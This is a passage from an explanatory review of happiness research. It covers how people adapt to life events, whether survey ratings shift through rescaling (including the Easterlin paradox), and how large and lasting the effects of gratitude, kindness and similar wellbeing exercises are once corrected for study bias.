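Nearly all of these results concern life satisfaction. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is the largest attempt to cover feelings as well. This meta-analysis pooled 188 publications with 65,911 participants and covered marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, finding work again, retirement and moving to a new place. For most of these events, the effects on life satisfaction were larger and more consistent across samples than the effects on feelings. After childbirth, life satisfaction and feelings moved in opposite directions.

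On average, people adapted within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce. They also adapted to bereavement, but more slowly than to divorce. The effect of unemployment lasted longer. In the pooled studies, wellbeing changed most in the first few months after an event, and yearly interviews mostly miss those changes.

*The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2019) tracked 18 events in a single Australian panel between 2002 and 2016. This avoided a problem with meta-analyses, which have to compare studies that measured different things in different people. Each year, panel members rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and answered nine questions about their mood and energy, such as whether they had been happy or felt worn out. The researchers compared scores from the two years before each event and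 the four years after it with scores from the year before that six-year period.

None of the 18 events improved both life satisfaction and affect overall. Marriage, childbirth and retirement raised life satisfaction but left affect unchanged overall. A big financial gain, such as an inheritance, raised both at first. Any improvement in affect from a good event was gone within two years, and only financial gains and retirement were still raising life satisfaction by the end. Separation, serious injury or illness and major financial losses lowered both measures, and people showed no sign of adapting to them. Promotions, being fired and the death of a friend made little difference once the researchers accounted for other events.

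This gap may exist partly because four of the nine questions were about energy, and parents of a baby will say they are worn out whether or not they are enjoying parenthood. But unemployment shows a similar split in a study that followed people much more closely. In *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes and colleagues repeatedly asked German jobseekers how they felt during the day. Becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on their feelings or sense of purpose, but some of them became less satisfied with their lives within the first month.

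The comparison below uses German figures from Clark and colleagues for the effect remaining after five years or more. The Australian findings come from Kettlewell and colleagues, who followed people for up to four years after each event.

| Event | Country | First-year effect on life satisfaction, in points (men / women) | Time to recovery | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, while it continues | Germany | −0.76 / −0.53 | None clear for men, about 4 years for women | −0.52 / −0.15 |
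| Layoff | Germany | −0.25 / −0.14 | 2 years for men, 1 for women | Nothing clear |
| Death of a spouse | Germany | −1.02 / −1.02 | About 2 years | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Divorce | Germany | −0.07 / −0.05 | Mostly over by the divorce | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Marriage | Germany | +0.31 / +0.39 | About 2 years | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | Germany | +0.06 / +0.18 | 1 year, then slightly negative until about year 5 | Nothing clear |
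| Separation | Australia | Large loss | None within 4 years | Lower life satisfaction and affect |
| Serious injury or illness | Australia | Loss | None within 4 years | Lower life satisfaction and affect |
| Major financial loss | Australia | Large loss | None within 4 years | Lower life satisfaction and affect |
| Major financial gain | Australia | Large gain | 2 years for affect | Higher life satisfaction |
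| Retirement | Australia | Gain | No lasting effect on affect | Higher life satisfaction |

### What newer work changes

Life events tend to come in clusters. People find a partner, move in together, marry and have children, often within a few years, and each step makes the next more likely. Researchers who study marriage and ignore everything else may credit it with the effect of moving in together. But adjusting for everything, including later events, removes part of marriage's own effect, such as the part that comes through having children.

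Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025), in *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, used data on 40,121 people from the German panel to test how much adjusting for other life events changes the estimated effect of each one. They compared a model that ignored other events, one that adjusted for all of them and one that adjusted only for earlier events. In the last model, which they preferred, a new partner, moving in together, marriage and childbirth all raised life satisfaction, while separation, unemployment and the death of a partner or child lowered it. The choice of model hardly affected the results for work and bereavement, but it slightly and consistently changed those for relationships and children.

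The Australian study has this weakness because its main model adjusts for all other events. That removes the effect of the birth that usually follows a pregnancy, so the benefit of pregnancy almost disappears. Clark and colleagues' slightly negative figures for parenthood may have a similar cause, since their equation holds income and health constant and a baby can affect both. However, they report much the same pattern without those two controls.

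The effects of unemployment also look less permanent in the newer work. In PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, Krämer describes them as "relatively small and transient", and says they were larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when German unemployment was much higher. He thinks people now find new jobs more easily. This conflicts with the older finding less than it seems to, because Clark and colleagues studied people who stayed unemployed, and most people don't. A typical spell today may do little lasting harm even if long-term unemployment is as bad as it ever was. The article also reports that women's life satisfaction fell more steeply than men's, the reverse of what Clark and colleagues found.

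### Why losses seem to outlast gains

Most of the lasting effects in these studies are bad ones, which fits the idea that people adapt more slowly to losses than to gains. Studies of income give some direct evidence. In a study of about 8,000 Germans described by Clark, Di Tella and colleagues found that the effect of a rise in income on life satisfaction was only 42% as large after four years as after one. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each year, it lost about a quarter of its size annually. A British study by Burchardt suggests that people get used to rises in income more easily than to falls.

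Luhmann and colleagues found no consistent link between how desirable an event is supposed to be and how it affects wellbeing. People recover from divorce and even from the death of a spouse. But Luhmann and Intelisano mention studies that found lasting gains after cosmetic surgery and after moves to greener parts of a city.

It may matter more whether the event keeps causing new problems. An unemployed man has to explain himself whenever someone asks what he does, and a woman with a spinal injury meets stairs every day. A wedding happens once, and many couples were already living together before it, so their daily lives change little. It also matters whether people can escape. They can leave a bad flat or a bad marriage, often through divorce, but they can't leave a disability, and the long-term unemployed are by definition people who haven't yet found work. The bad conditions that last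 long enough for researchers to study their effects over many years are therefore often the ones people couldn't fix.

Two features of the measurements add to this impression. People choose most good events and look forward to them, so part of the gain comes before the event, and a simple before-and-after comparison doesn't include it. Losses also start out larger than gains. If a quarter of the original effect remained in each case, marriage would leave a man 0.08 points better off and unemployment would leave him 0.25 points worse off. The loss from unemployment would be much easier to notice, even though he had adapted to both in the same proportion.

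### How much people differ

An average can hide lasting changes in individuals. If a third of newly married people ended up a point happier, a third a point less happy and the rest unchanged, the average change would be zero and everyone would seem to have adapted. Luhmann and Intelisano report that about 20% of people in long-running panel studies have large, lasting changes in life satisfaction, some up and some down.

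Some researchers have tried to sort people into types by how they respond to major life stressors. They usually find three or four types, and the most common is a "resilient" group whose wellbeing barely changes. However, the statistical method used to find these groups can exaggerate the size of the resilient one. Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, used a simpler description for decades of German data on divorce, widowhood and unemployment, treating responses as a continuous range around the average, much like differences in height. On average, life satisfaction was already low for years before these events. Someone who was struggling long before a divorce may show little further change when it comes, which is another reason for caution about resilience.

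Many people do seem to cope well with stressful events, at least over a year. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had gone through such events with similar people who hadn't, and found that life satisfaction, self-esteem, gratitude, and senses of belonging and meaning remained fairly stable over the year. However, the study was shorter than the German and Australian panels, and it grouped many kinds of event into three categories, so milder events could mask the effects of severe and lasting losses.

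Nobody can yet reliably predict who will recover. Agreeable people adapted faster to disability in one study, and conscientious people suffered more from unemployment in others, but researchers often failed to find personality effects in new samples. People who feel in control of their lives may be somewhat better protected. Support from friends and family made no clear difference to how well people adapted in the studies that Luhmann and Intelisano reviewed.

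## Do people adapt, or do they change how they answer?

Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 while living in a damp, noisy flat. She moves to a quiet house with a garden, and two years later she says 7 again. She may have adapted and feel no better than she did in the flat. Or she may feel much better but have a new idea of how good life can get, so a 7 now stands for more than it used to. Researchers call the second possibility rescaling, or a change in scale use.

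If the woman has adapted, better housing doesn't raise wellbeing for long, but if she now uses the scale differently, the gain lasts and her ratings don't show it. The same doubt applies to losses. A man who returns to his old rating after an injury may have recovered, or he may have lowered his idea of the best life he could have.

### The Easterlin paradox

The question matters most for whole countries. At any one time, richer people report higher life satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries have higher averages. Yet when a country's economy grows for decades, its average life satisfaction tends to stay flat. The economist Richard Easterlin described this pattern, now called the Easterlin paradox, in 1974.

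Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, combined American polls that used the Cantril ladder into a long-run record. Income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008. The average rating was 6.58 in 1959, 6.44 in 1989 and 7.28 in 2008, but the rise after 1989 coincides with changes in the survey used, and ratings show no clear trend within any of the three survey series.

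Some economists dispute the paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that average wellbeing rose with income in at least some countries. They showed that the wording of the question in Japan had changed over the years, and that ratings rose with income during periods when it stayed the same. Easterlin replied that such studies use short series, which mostly capture recessions and recoveries. Prati and Senik note that average wellbeing stayed flat as incomes grew in most rich countries and in India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

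Comparison with other people is one explanation for flat ratings. When everyone's income grows, the rich stay ahead of the poor, but nobody gets further ahead. Adaptation also explains the flat trend, but Clark points out that it has trouble explaining the other half of the paradox, that the rich are happier than the poor. If people get used to any income, that difference should disappear. The rich could stay happier only if their recent raises were bigger, so inequality would have to keep growing, and in some countries with flat ratings it hasn't.

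A change in how people use the scale can explain both findings. The top of the Cantril ladder is "the best possible life for you", and the economist Angus Deaton argued that this standard rises with living standards. People who answer in the same year share roughly the same standard, so the rich give higher ratings. Over fifty years the standard rises, so average ratings can stay flat even as people get richer.

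Prati and Senik write the difference between adaptation and a change in scale use roughly like this:

adaptation: answer = f(feeling), where feeling = h(circumstances, standard)

change in scale use: answer = f(feeling, standard), where feeling = h(circumstances).

In both cases a rising standard can keep the answer flat while circumstances improve, so the answers alone can't show which is happening.

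### Asking people about the past

Prati and Senik used a question that asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. People answer it in the same interview as the question about the present, so presumably they use the same scale for both. In 1964 Americans rated their current lives 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier 5.92. But in 1959 the average had been 6.58. If people remembered correctly, a life they rated 6.58 in 1959 was only a 5.92 on the scale they used in 1964, so the scale had moved by 0.66 points. Prati and Senik allow 0.12 points for faulty memory, which leaves 0.54. Adding that to the reported rise of 0.23 gives a real rise of 0.77 points in five years.

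They repeated this step up to 2008. If the whole scale moved up, American wellbeing roughly doubled. If only the top rose, wellbeing reached about two and a half times its earlier level, or 17.2 on the 1959 scale of 0 to 10.

These gains depend on the allowance for memory error, which comes from 1,647 Americans who rated their lives in January 2024 and, two weeks later, recalled how their lives had been at the time. Prati and Senik assume that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. As a check, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and found about the same average error for both. But people can reconstruct an income more easily than a feeling. In the version where the whole scale slides, it moves by 5.57 points over nine steps, or about 0.62 per step. If people underrated their lives of five years ago by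 0.74 points instead of the assumed 0.12, memory error would explain the entire shift.

An error of that size is possible. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik compared current and recalled satisfaction among more than 60,000 adults in four countries and interpreted the gaps as biased memory. On their reading, happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much theirs had worsened. People may also infer what their past was like from their beliefs about how they have changed. The psychologist Michael Ross described students who took a study-skills course that had no effect. Afterwards they rated their skills no higher than before, but remembered starting out worse than they had reported at the time. Easterlin explains the low ratings of the past similarly. He thinks people recall their old income and judge how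 it would feel to live on it now, which would lead them to rate the past low even if they had adapted completely.

Still, people don't always remember the past as worse. Ukrainians gave the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But looking back in 2023, they rated 2018 much higher, and the corrected figures show a fall of almost two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by ordinary ratings, despite the lockdowns, but the corrected figures show a fall instead of a rise.

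Prati and Senik also tested the corrected figures on 990 people in Britain. Changes in ordinary ratings correlated at 0.34 with people's direct statements that life had become better or worse, while corrected changes correlated at 0.53 to 0.60. This supports the correction less strongly than it appears to, because the correction and the direct statements both rely on what people remembered in the same interview. Predicting later events is a fairer test. In German data from the 1980s, corrected changes were better than ordinary changes at predicting who would marry or have a child in the following year, and about equally good at predicting who would leave unemployment.

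People notice some of the changes in how they use the scale. Of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. Prati and Senik conclude that adaptation and changes in scale use probably both play a part, and that American wellbeing neither stayed flat nor more than doubled.

*Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) compared Tongans who won a visa lottery to move to New Zealand with applicants who lost, who serve as a proper comparison group. The winners' incomes rose a great deal. On a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the richest, they placed themselves no higher than the losers did, yet about 0.75 steps above where they remembered standing in Tonga. They seem to have changed how they used the ladder. But the winners' happiness also fell relative to the losers', while their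 mental health improved, so it wasn't simply that their wellbeing had improved in general and they were rating it on a stricter scale.

### Questions with a known answer

Another approach doesn't rely on memory. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, which are meant to have the same objective answer for everyone. If people answer them differently, they must be using the scale differently. Suppose Ana and Ben read descriptions of the same two lives. Ana rates them 4 and 8, and Ben rates them 5 and 7. Ben's ratings are closer to the middle, and each equals 3 plus half of Ana's. When he rates his own life 6.5, that corresponds to a 7 from Ana.

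Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how about 3,350 online workers used rating scales, and these differences were related to demographic characteristics. In 2013, Angelini and colleagues used vignettes, which are descriptions of fictional people, to correct for such differences in ten European countries. After the correction, Denmark fell from first place in life satisfaction to fifth.

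These methods fail if people see the described life differently, for instance because someone who has had a bad back may consider it more serious than someone who hasn't. Researchers have also mostly used them to compare different people. To separate adaptation from a change in how people use the scale, they would have to ask the same people the same calibration questions before and after a change in their lives.

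### Ratings and later behaviour

People's ratings of their feelings predict what they later do, which they shouldn't if the numbers meant little. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found this in about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave low ratings to their neighbourhood, partner or job were more likely to leave it later, and low ratings also preceded hospital visits. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a step down from 4 to 3 went with about the same increase in leaving as a step from 8 to 7.

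This is good evidence that people use the scale in a fairly orderly way at any given time, but it doesn't show that the scale stays fixed. If everyone slowly became stricter in their ratings, the least satisfied people in each year would still be the most likely to leave. A better test would be whether a 7 predicts the same behaviour today as it did in the 1980s, although changes in divorce law or the job market could also affect that.

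### Can the ranking of two averages be trusted?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a problem that would exist even if everyone always used the scale in the same way. Survey answers rank feelings, but nobody knows the distances between the ranks. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half the people answer 5 and half answer 8. The averages are 7 and 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 is worth three ordinary points, the 8s count as 10, and the second town's average becomes 7.5. The order of the two averages is certain to hold however the steps are spaced only if one town has at least as large a share of people at or above every point on the scale. Neither town does here, because the first has more people at 6 or above and the second has more at 8 or above.

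Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that feelings follow a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if the spread is exactly the same in both groups. Suppose feelings h have an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and that true happiness is e^(ch), with c above zero, so that each step up the scale is worth more than the last. Then

average happiness = e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

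The group with the larger spread gains more as c grows and eventually overtakes the other. If the averages are 6.8 and 6.6 and the variances (σ²) are 4 and 5, the ranking reverses once c passes 0.4. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang applied this reasoning to the Easterlin paradox and found that whether the paradox exists depends on which of the two shapes the distribution of happiness has.

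*A Happy Probability* (2024) responds that researchers should ask how close the scale is to having equal steps, since small departures may make no practical difference. In the example above, c = 0.4 makes the step from 9 to 10 about 37 times as large as the step from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. People also seem to divide scales evenly without being told to. When Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked respondents to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old", the respondents chose equal intervals of about 15 years.

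*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) tested how far wellbeing research depends on the assumption that the steps on a response scale are equal. An experiment on how people use these scales found only mild departures from equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing and looked for the smallest distortion of the scale that would reverse each result. About 60% of the results could change sign if any distortion that kept the answers in order was allowed, compared with about 20% if distortions were no larger than the experiment made plausible. Results with strong statistical support were much less likely to change sign.

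The relative sizes of effects were far less secure. The amount of income that would make up for unemployment could vary tenfold under plausible distortions. This matters for adaptation because the share of an effect that fades is also a relative size. A man who falls from 7 to 5 and climbs back to 6 has recovered half of his loss if the steps are equal, but two thirds if the step from 5 to 6 is twice as large as the step from 6 to 7.

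### How much should the estimates of adaptation change?

The doubts are most serious for national trends. In the French surveys that Prati and Senik used, the scale shifted upwards by about 0.12 points a year, which comes to 0.24 points over two years but 6 points over fifty. A flat national average over half a century is therefore weak evidence that wellbeing has not changed. The doubts are less serious for panel studies of life events, which cover shorter periods and can remove any drift that affects everyone.

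Going through an event can still change how people answer. Prati and Senik estimated first-year effects on life satisfaction, in points, for Germany from 1985 to 1987, with and without their correction.

| Event | Ordinary ratings | Corrected, whole scale slides | Corrected, only the top moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.21 | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Birth of a child | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Leaving unemployment | +0.92 | +1.04 | +1.92 |
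| Becoming unemployed | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.50 |
| Death of a spouse | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

The correction makes every good event look better, but it doesn't consistently make bad events look worse. The bereavement figures come from only 70 cases, and the unemployment figures conflict with British results. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found that people's use of the scale usually shifts in the same direction as their satisfaction, and especially strongly after job loss and widowhood. If unemployed people do start giving higher scores for the same level of satisfaction, ordinary ratings understate their loss.

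So the estimates for good events should need more revision than those for bad ones. The German income study found that 42% of the first-year effect remained after four years. The true figure is at least about 42%, assuming that people with higher incomes became stricter in their ratings and that the steps on the scale are roughly equal. How much more remained is unknown, because the German panel asked its members about the previous year's satisfaction only from 1984 to 1987, which is too short a period to correct estimates of adaptation over many years. The estimates of lasting harm from long-term unemployment and disability need less revision, since the harm appears even in the ordinary ratings.

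Random assignment doesn't settle whether people adapted or changed how they answer. Clark describes a trial in Uganda that gave walking aids to people with limited mobility. They moved better, but the gain in wellbeing had disappeared after a year. They may have got used to walking, or they may have begun to judge their lives by the standards of people who can walk. A comparison group cancels out changes in how everyone uses the rating scale, but not changes caused by the treatment itself. The same limit applies to trials of a gratitude exercise or an AI system that influences how people rate their lives.

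## How well do gratitude, kindness and similar exercises work, and for how long?

A wellbeing exercise is a short activity that people do by themselves to feel better, such as writing down things they are grateful for. Most exercises take minutes and cost nothing, so even a small gain would be worth having if it lasted. *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* (White, Uttl and Holder, 2019) traces the idea to the 1970s, when the psychologist Michael Fordyce taught people 14 techniques, including spending more time with others and not worrying. Later researchers mostly tested one technique at a time.

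| Exercise | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Gratitude list | Write down about five things from the past week that they are grateful for |
| Gratitude letter or visit | Write to someone who helped them, and in some versions deliver the letter in person |
| Three good things | Each night for a week, write down three things that went well and why |
| Mental subtraction | Pick something they are grateful for and describe life without it |
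| Signature strengths | Fill in a questionnaire about their character, then use one of their top five strengths in a new way each day |
| Best possible self | Describe a future in which everything has gone as well as it could |
| Acts of kindness | Do something like five kind things a day for a week, such as holding a door or helping a fellow student revise, and report on them each evening |

### How the estimates shrank

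In 2009, Nancy Sin and Sonja Lyubomirsky published the first meta-analysis of these exercises. They gave their results as correlations. Here the correlation r shows how closely people's wellbeing goes with whether they did the exercise, and for two groups of equal size it converts to an effect size by

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²).

The average effect on wellbeing across 49 studies was r = .29, which converts to d = 0.58 ÷ 0.957 ≈ 0.61, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 10 scale. That is well above the average 0.7-point drop associated with losing a partner or a job. The figure looks too high, even for a set of studies that included some courses of therapy.

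Bolier, Haverman and colleagues (2013), in *Positive psychology interventions*, included only randomised trials and left out mindfulness and several kinds of therapy. The average effect on subjective wellbeing was d = 0.34 (r = .17), or d = 0.26 without two unusually favourable studies. Bolier and colleagues also checked each study on six points of method, such as whether the analysis included dropouts. They rated 20 of the 39 studies as low quality, and none passed on all six points.

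White and colleagues then reanalyzed both sets of studies. Sin and Lyubomirsky had taken a simple average, in which a study of 20 people counts as much as a study of 200. Giving larger studies more weight lowered their figure from .29 to .24. The bigger problem was small-study bias, the tendency of small published studies to report larger effects than large studies do.

Suppose an exercise has a true effect of 0.2. With n people in each group, chance typically shifts the measured effect up or down by about √(2/n), the standard error. For 20 people per group that is 0.32, and a result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.62, three times the true effect. Journals prefer significant results, so the small studies they publish are mostly those in which chance inflated the effect. With 200 people per group the threshold is about 0.2, and roughly half of all such studies pass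 it without much help from chance.

The correction uses the pattern that this leaves behind. Imagine that the published studies look like this:

| People per group | Standard error | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The three effects average 0.51, or 0.40 when weighted by precision. They lie on the line effect = 0.20 + 1.5 × standard error. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero, so on that line it would have an effect of 0.20. White and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, called limit meta-analysis, which also allows for real differences between studies.

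| Studies | r | d | Points on a 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sin and Lyubomirsky, as published | .29 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| The same, weighted by study size | .24 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| The same, corrected for small-study bias | .08 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| The same, with effects recalculated from the original papers and corrected | .10 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Bolier and colleagues, as published | .17 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
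| The same, corrected | .13 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

White and colleagues estimated the effect on wellbeing at about r = .10. In the studies Sin and Lyubomirsky reviewed, the corrected effect on depression was close to zero.

The correction can be too large, because small studies sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than bias. One of the smallest studies gave eight patients individual therapy and compared them with eight others, while most of the large ones gave strangers a task over the internet. Therapy may work better than those tasks. Among the randomised trials in Bolier and colleagues' review, White and colleagues found no clear link between a study's size and its effect on subjective wellbeing. Together, the two reviews suggest an effect of 0.4 to 0.5 points when the exercise ends.

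### Gratitude, and what the other group was doing

Gratitude exercises have the most evidence. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) pooled 145 papers with 24,804 participants in 28 countries. The average effect was g = 0.19, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.22, and it held up in checks for publication bias. This is almost the same as White and colleagues' corrected figure for wellbeing exercises in general. Effects were larger in studies that measured pleasant feelings and in studies that combined several gratitude exercises.

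That average covers studies with very different comparison groups. Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*. They ran two studies with American online workers, 1,155 in the first and 1,579 in the second, and randomly assigned each person to a gratitude exercise or one of four comparison tasks. They preregistered the second study, publicly fixing their hypotheses before they collected the data. Half of the participants finished their exercise in under three minutes, and everyone rated their feelings and life satisfaction immediately afterwards.

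| What the comparison group did | Approximate advantage of gratitude in pleasant feelings (g) |
|---|---|
| Listed five hassles from the past day | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Only answered the questionnaires | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Listed five events, or five interesting events, from the past day | 0.30 to 0.40 |

The first two rows are for the most effective gratitude exercises. Listing hassles put people in a worse mood than doing nothing, so the effect in the top row combines the benefit of the gratitude exercise with the harm of listing hassles. Dang and colleagues advise against using hassles lists as a comparison, though several researchers have done so. Robert Emmons and Michael McCullough, whose 2003 experiments made gratitude lists popular, included both a hassles group and an events group in their first experiment. White and colleagues used the events group as the comparison and got r = .10 for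 pleasant feelings, or d = 0.20.

Writing a thank-you letter or sending a thank-you text improved people's mood most. Tasks that made people feel more grateful also made them happier, and differences in the average gratitude they produced accounted for about 90% of the differences between tasks in pleasant feelings. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because participants rated "grateful" and "happy" in the same list of adjectives, minutes after a researcher had asked them to be thankful. Letters and texts also left people feeling more indebted.

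One of the seven exercises asked participants to consider why good things happened to them, and in the second study it was among the three best for mood. This is mild evidence against Wilson and Gilbert's theory that explaining a good event makes it less enjoyable, although the exercise also asked participants to think about what they had given in return and what more they could do.

For life satisfaction, mental subtraction and the gratitude letter did best in the first study. In the second, the gratitude text and a letter to God did best, but a plain list of interesting events did about as well. Dang and colleagues found no consistent effect on life satisfaction, and they doubt that even the effects on mood lasted more than a few minutes.

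Several of the same researchers then tested six brief gratitude exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*). They compared the exercises with three other tasks and again measured the results immediately afterwards. Pleasant feelings rose by d = 0.37 and unpleasant feelings fell by d = 0.22. Life satisfaction rose by d = 0.12, or about 0.24 points. People who have just listed the good things in their lives will have those things in mind when they rate their lives, so a rise this small may not outlast the survey.

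The effects also varied between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.19 depending on the outcome. If the standard deviation for life satisfaction were 0.10, the lowest of these figures, and countries followed a bell curve around the average gain of 0.12, about one country in nine would see no gain or a loss. Coles and colleagues conclude that someone who introduced these exercises in a randomly chosen country could count on better moods but not on any of the other benefits.

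Repeating the exercise over several days helps somewhat, at least for as long as people keep doing it. *What is the Optimal Way to Give Thanks?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered trial in which students thanked someone in an unsent letter, by text or on social media, while a comparison group kept a log of their activities. They did this three times over about four days, and the gratitude groups were asked to thank a different person each time so that they wouldn't get used to the exercise. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gratitude groups gained about 0.4 points in positive emotions relative to the comparison group, an effect size of roughly 0.3. They had started slightly lower, so they finished only about 0.2 points ahead. Most of the relative gain came from a fall in the comparison group's positive emotions from one survey to the next, while those of the gratitude groups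 hardly changed. Gratitude may have protected students from a bad week, or keeping a log may have lowered the comparison group's mood.

Life satisfaction rose in both groups, and by about 0.1 points more on a 1-to-5 scale in the gratitude groups. These figures cover 916 of the 1,105 students Walsh and colleagues recruited. Following rules set in advance, the researchers excluded those who skipped the task, put in no effort or rushed the survey. People told to practise gratitude by a school or an employer would probably gain less on average, because some won't do it.

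### Kindness

Researchers often test kindness by asking people to do several kind acts a day, or by giving them a small sum to spend on someone else while a comparison group spends the same amount on themselves. In *Happy to help?*, Curry, Rowland and colleagues (2018) combined 27 experiments of both kinds, with 4,045 people. Being kind raised the giver's wellbeing by 0.28 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.41. Curry and colleagues estimated that this equals about 0.6 points on a 0 to 10 scale, and they found no sign of publication bias.

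The studies behind that figure were small. The average group had 79 people, and a study with groups of that size will detect an effect of 0.28 only 42% of the time. Curry and colleagues recommend at least 202 people per group. Lyubomirsky, Sheldon and David Schkade published the most cited paper on the subject in 2005, but they didn't report the number of people in their kindness experiment or the size of the effect. The data were no longer available when Curry and colleagues asked for them.

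Individual results ranged from −0.46 to 1.25. The largest came from a study in which some people passed an item on for others to use while the comparison group threw it in the bin, so part of the gap may reflect the comparison group's discomfort about waste. The two largest trials of kind acts found much smaller effects. The one with 474 adults found an effect on happiness of 0.08, and the one with about 416 Canadian schoolchildren found effects between −0.12 and 0.07 on three measures of wellbeing. A third large trial, with 354 people, found larger effects, from 0.15 to 0.36.

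In a later preregistered trial, described in Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny*, researchers asked participants to be kind to others, be kind to themselves, or just list what they did each day. After four weeks, being kind to others had made no difference to wellbeing. Preregistered trials of spending money on other people have had more positive results.

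One possible reason for the difference is that kindness helps the giver only under certain conditions. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* lists three: a caring connection with the other person, a free choice to help, and a clear sign that the help did some good. A participant assigned five kind acts a day has little choice about helping, and may never learn whether an act such as holding a door did any good. Choosing a present for a friend meets all three conditions. This explanation fits the results, but researchers would need to vary the conditions within one large trial to confirm it.

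Popular advice does not yet reflect these findings. For example, *Doing Random Acts of Kindness Is Good for You* (Cook, 2026), an article for general readers, still cites the 2018 review to support its advice. On the present evidence, that review's estimate of 0.28 is probably too high for kind acts done on instruction, and the true effect may be close to zero.

### Social contact, mindfulness and the strict reviews

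Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, have reviewed the field twice using unusually strict standards. In 2023 they looked at five strategies the media often recommend: gratitude, socialising, mindfulness or meditation, exercise, and time in nature. Only 57 studies met their standards (Medical Xpress, 2023). Dunn told Science News, in *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, that 95% of the studies of meditation, exercise and nature had too few participants to be trustworthy.

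Even the larger studies often had a comparison group that made the strategy look more effective than it was. Folk and Dunn found a dozen exercise studies with enough people. In five of them, people felt happier after a single workout, but only compared with people who had done something dull, such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary about bookbinding.

Their next review covered preregistered experiments on any strategy. Preregistration matters because researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can usually find one that gives a significant result. Folk and Dunn found 48 papers, containing 65 studies according to NZ Herald's *The science of happiness*. They found evidence of benefits from gratitude, sociability, spending on others and gifts of cash, but no clear evidence of benefits from volunteering, random acts of kindness or meditation. The benefits were small.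 Dunn told Scientific American that if the strategies were a diet, people might lose about four pounds.

The evidence on social contact comes from a few trials. In one, researchers asked 71 adults to be bold, talkative and outgoing for a week, and 76 others to be modest, sensitive and quiet. The outgoing group reported better moods, although naturally introverted people benefited less. Holding back for a week may have lowered the other group's mood, much as listing hassles did, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from being outgoing. In another, commuters talked to a stranger on their journey. TIME notes that gains from talking to strangers were short-lived, and that the studies in the 2023 review didn't test spending more time with close friends and family. That seems a more promising way to get a lasting effect, since a friendship can continue for years.

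The later review included only two preregistered studies of mindfulness, so the lack of clear evidence mostly reflects a lack of trials. The review also excluded meditation research on people with mental health diagnoses. Simon Goldberg, a psychologist who studies meditation, objected that Folk and Dunn had left out hundreds of studies and were "throwing lots of babies out with the bathwater". He considers it obvious that meditation training reduces symptoms of anxiety and depression. That may well be true of people who have such symptoms, even if the training has little or no effect on people who are already well.

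Other scientists question the strict rules in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people*. The neuroscientist Geoffrey Bird argues that preregistration doesn't turn a bad study into a good one, and that researchers can combine small studies. Peter Malinowski, who studies meditation, warns against "binning" all research done under older standards. In the same piece, Bruce Hood, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, defends the review and thinks recommendations should stay tentative until better studies exist.

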